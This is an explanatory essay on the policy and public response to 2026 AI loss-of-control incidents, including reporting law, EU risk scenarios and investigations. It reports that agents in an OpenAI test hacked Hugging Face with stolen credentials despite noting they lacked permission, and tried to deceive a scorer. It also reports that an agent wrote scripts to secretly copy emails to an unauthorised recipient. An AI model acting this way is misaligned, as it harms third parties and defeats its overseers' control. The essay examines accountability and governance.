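SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents that fall short of a catastrophe. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during a test designed to produce it. Lawyers could disagree about whether this exclusion covers the Hugging Face agents, because OpenAI had designed the test to produce hacking, but not attempts to deceive the scorer.

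The European Union goes further and asks companies to write the examples themselves. Developers can choose to follow its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to consider four risks from their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must develop scenarios of how each risk they identify might come about, and use these when they assess the model.

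This makes the people with the most information about the systems responsible for answering the skeptic's question. OpenAI's engineers know which internal services their agents can reach, while an outside writer has to guess. But a company has a reason to choose scenarios that its existing precautions can handle. Before July 2026, only an unusually honest scenario writer would have predicted that staff would see an improvised message board and let the test continue.

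### After the incidents of 2026

Forlini faulted Coxon for being vague, but she thinks his post spread so widely partly because the Hugging Face attack had already given people a tangible example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, though one person can account for many of them. She also mentions growing anxiety about jobs and data centres' energy use. If she's right, worries about present harms helped to spread a warning about extinction, whereas *Nature* feared that such warnings would distract people from present harms.

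Companies changed how they talked about the risk. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI called the attack a warning shot for itself and "for the world". By September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI were calling for slower development. OpenAI also disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour, announced a system for reporting such incidents, and warned that development couldn't responsibly continue at full speed for much longer.

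Regular incident reports may do more to answer skeptics than the speeches. According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI reported in November that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but wasn't sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. In this small, specific case, a precaution may have caused a new problem, and outsiders can ask OpenAI how it responded.

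Governments mostly responded with investigations. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states, some acting jointly. Officials differed on what the problem was. Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation into hacking and the existential risk of AI products, while Alabama's attorney general announced one into a data breach. A new United Nations scientific panel on AI defined loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

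Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that observers overreacted and too readily accepted the industry's story about powerful agents, when OpenAI had simply failed to restrict them properly. He is right about the restrictions, but he also denies that the agents were hacking. That is hard to reconcile with their use of stolen credentials and their own notes that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face.

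Kapoor and Narayanan present their September 2026 response to the incidents, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Many people in AI safety saw the incidents as a crisis for alignment, while a security engineer would be more likely to ask why agents in a supposedly isolated test could reach the internet.

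Nguyen and colleagues worry that investigators will concentrate on the agents' behaviour and end up making OpenAI's defence for it. Calling an agent "rogue" makes the incident sound like something that happened to the company, when managers had decided how to design the test and which safeguards to turn off. Their warning is fair, but investigators who looked only at managers would miss how training had rewarded agents for probing systems they were supposed to leave alone. Fixing the sandbox protects the next company in Hugging Face's position, and fixing the training might do that too. The training would also matter most if the next system were much more capable.
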